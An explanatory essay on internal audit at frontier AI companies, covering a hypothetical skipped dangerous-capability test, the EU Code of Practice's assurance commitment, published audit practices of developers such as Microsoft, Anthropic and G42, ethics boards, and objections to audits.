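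Sampling would be risky here. If the company released 40 versions in a year and one lacked a test, a random sample of ten would have only a one-in-four chance of including it. Since the records are digital, the auditors could check all 40.

The report lists the dangerous-capability test for the engineer's model as done, but the auditors find no log. They ask the team for the log before drawing any conclusion, because it could be in the wrong place. The manager then admits that the team skipped the test to meet the launch date, and the auditors learn of it without the engineer having to speak to anyone.

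In Gomez and colleagues' sample audit report, a finding includes a risk rating, the problem, its likely effect, a recommendation, management's response, and an owner with a due date. Here, the auditors might rate the finding as high risk and recommend that the company run the test immediately and block any future release without a log. They would later check whether the company had done both. They would not decide whether to withdraw the model, because they might have to audit that decision.

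If this audit is yearly, a test skipped the day after the auditors finish could go unnoticed for almost a year while the model is in public use. An automated check run by the auditors could flag a release with no test log on the same day. But if the company came to rely on that check to stop bad releases, the auditors would be running a safeguard, and someone else would have to audit it.

### What the EU's code asks for

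The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can meet their safety duties under the AI Act. Its eighth commitment closely follows the three lines model. Signatories should make someone responsible for each of four jobs: overseeing the company's management of severe risks, managing those risks, monitoring how well they are managed, and giving the board assurance that the whole process is adequate.

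The code presumes that an arrangement is sufficient if the heads of research or product manage the risks that their work creates and at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them. That other executive "must not also be responsible" for research or product development. Anthropic appears to have its chief science officer serve as Responsible Scaling Officer, which would not meet this condition unless another executive did the monitoring.

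The code assigns assurance to someone such as a head of internal audit, supported by an internal audit department "or equivalent" and by outside reviewers as appropriate. Management bodies must also ensure that these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The requirements are lighter for small and medium-sized companies, whose directors may periodically assess the process themselves.

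This does not strictly require developers to create an audit department. The general rule mentions internal auditors only "if available," and a large developer could argue that some other body is equivalent. Following the code is also optional. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission could start enforcing the Act against them on August 2, 2026. Even so, a developer that signed the code but had nobody to give its board assurance would find that hard to explain.

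### Which developers have one

No leading developer's published safety policy clearly describes an internal audit department that tests its safety work. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on this point. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 percent, because it says its framework is subject to independent internal audit, but the researchers could not tell whether those auditors examine AI risks or only whether staff follow procedure. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 25 percent for promising internal audits of compliance with its policy. Anthropic also scored 25 percent, for internal compliance reviews and independent checks of some risk assessments, but it did not specify an audit department. Seven companies scored zero, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

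The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index found little change. It found no audit function of any kind in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. It listed outside security audits for OpenAI and the yearly outside review of procedures for Anthropic.

These reviews cover published documents, so they could miss a department that a company has not described. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company are publicly traded and presumably have internal auditors for their finances and other risks. Outsiders cannot tell whether those auditors ask to see the log of a weapons test. A company can also promise audits and not carry them out. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to act on them.

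Their results still suggest that developers could improve their governance without inventing new practices. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would score 75 percent for governance, while the median company scored 20 percent. The gap was smaller for risk analysis, probably because good methods for it do not exist yet, whereas banks have had internal auditors for decades.

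### How an ethics board differs

Some companies prefer an ethics board, which advises on, or sometimes decides, whether a product or project is acceptable. In a separate 2023 paper, Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier examined how to design one, including who should sit on the board and whether its decisions should bind the company.

Board members can come from inside or outside the company. G42's Frontier AI Governance Board, which does similar work, consists of its chief responsible AI officer, its head of responsible AI, its head of technology risk and its general counsel. All four are managers, so the board is closer to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group than to an independent check. A board of outsiders could include people whom the product might harm, a point of view that auditors seldom bring. But outsiders usually serve part-time and see what the company chooses to show them, so they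 would probably not find a missing log.

An ethics board can object to a release that followed every rule if it thinks the rules are too weak or the product is a bad idea. Auditors mostly check whether the company's controls are sound and whether people follow them. If the ethics board's decisions are binding, it becomes one of the bodies that approve releases, and auditors should examine whether it had accurate information.

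A board that management created is vulnerable because management can usually replace its members or stop consulting it. Outsiders may learn little about this, as a change at Google DeepMind shows. An earlier version of its safety framework named three councils that could review its plans for dangerous models. Stelling and colleagues noted that version 3.0 replaced the names with "appropriate governance function." The councils may well have continued their work, but nobody outside the company could hold Google to using them. A head of audit whom only the directors could remove would be harder for management to sideline.

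Internal auditors and an ethics board can work together. Schuett lists ethics boards, outside auditors and independent teams that attack models as checks a company needs in case management captures its internal auditors. The auditors could in turn verify the information the ethics board reads.

### Objections

Auditors traditionally come from finance, and an auditor who doesn't understand model evaluations may accept a poor one. Schuett suggests both training auditors in AI and training AI governance experts in auditing. Some audit work, such as finding that a test has no log, depends more on persistence and access than on knowledge of machine learning. But judging whether a test was hard enough takes expertise that the developer's own researchers have and that rival companies will pay a lot for. Outside specialists could provide some of this expertise, though many of them also work for the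 developers they would be judging.

Cost is a smaller problem. Gomez and colleagues' sample plan allots 280 days to three audits, which cover a cyberattack test, a safety filter and incident response. That is little more than one person's working year, although a full program would cover many more areas.

The directors may also ignore what the auditors tell them. Paul Moore said he had warned the board of HBOS, and the bank kept growing until it needed a rescue. Internal audit cannot make directors care about safety, but a written finding with an owner and a due date shows that the company knew about the problem, which makes their neglect easier to prove. Some directors might prefer not to have this record, which is a good reason for the law to require audits. Schuett expects regulation to be necessary eventually, though Illinois's SB 315 relies on outside auditors instead.

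The hardest objection to answer is that auditors may approve a developer's procedures without noticing real dangers. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it failed to patch known weaknesses that hackers then exploited. Gomez and colleagues also cite Boeing, where staff did not follow documented procedures for the 737 MAX. Both cases show why auditors need to check what staff do as well as what the documents require.

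Checking that staff followed a procedure is not enough if the procedure is bad. In 2024, Anthropic found that some evaluations lacked basic techniques. Auditors who only checked for logs would have passed those evaluations. To catch the problem, they would have had to repeat an evaluation with better techniques or hire someone who could. If auditors do neither, their report should say that they checked whether the tests took place, not whether the model was safe.
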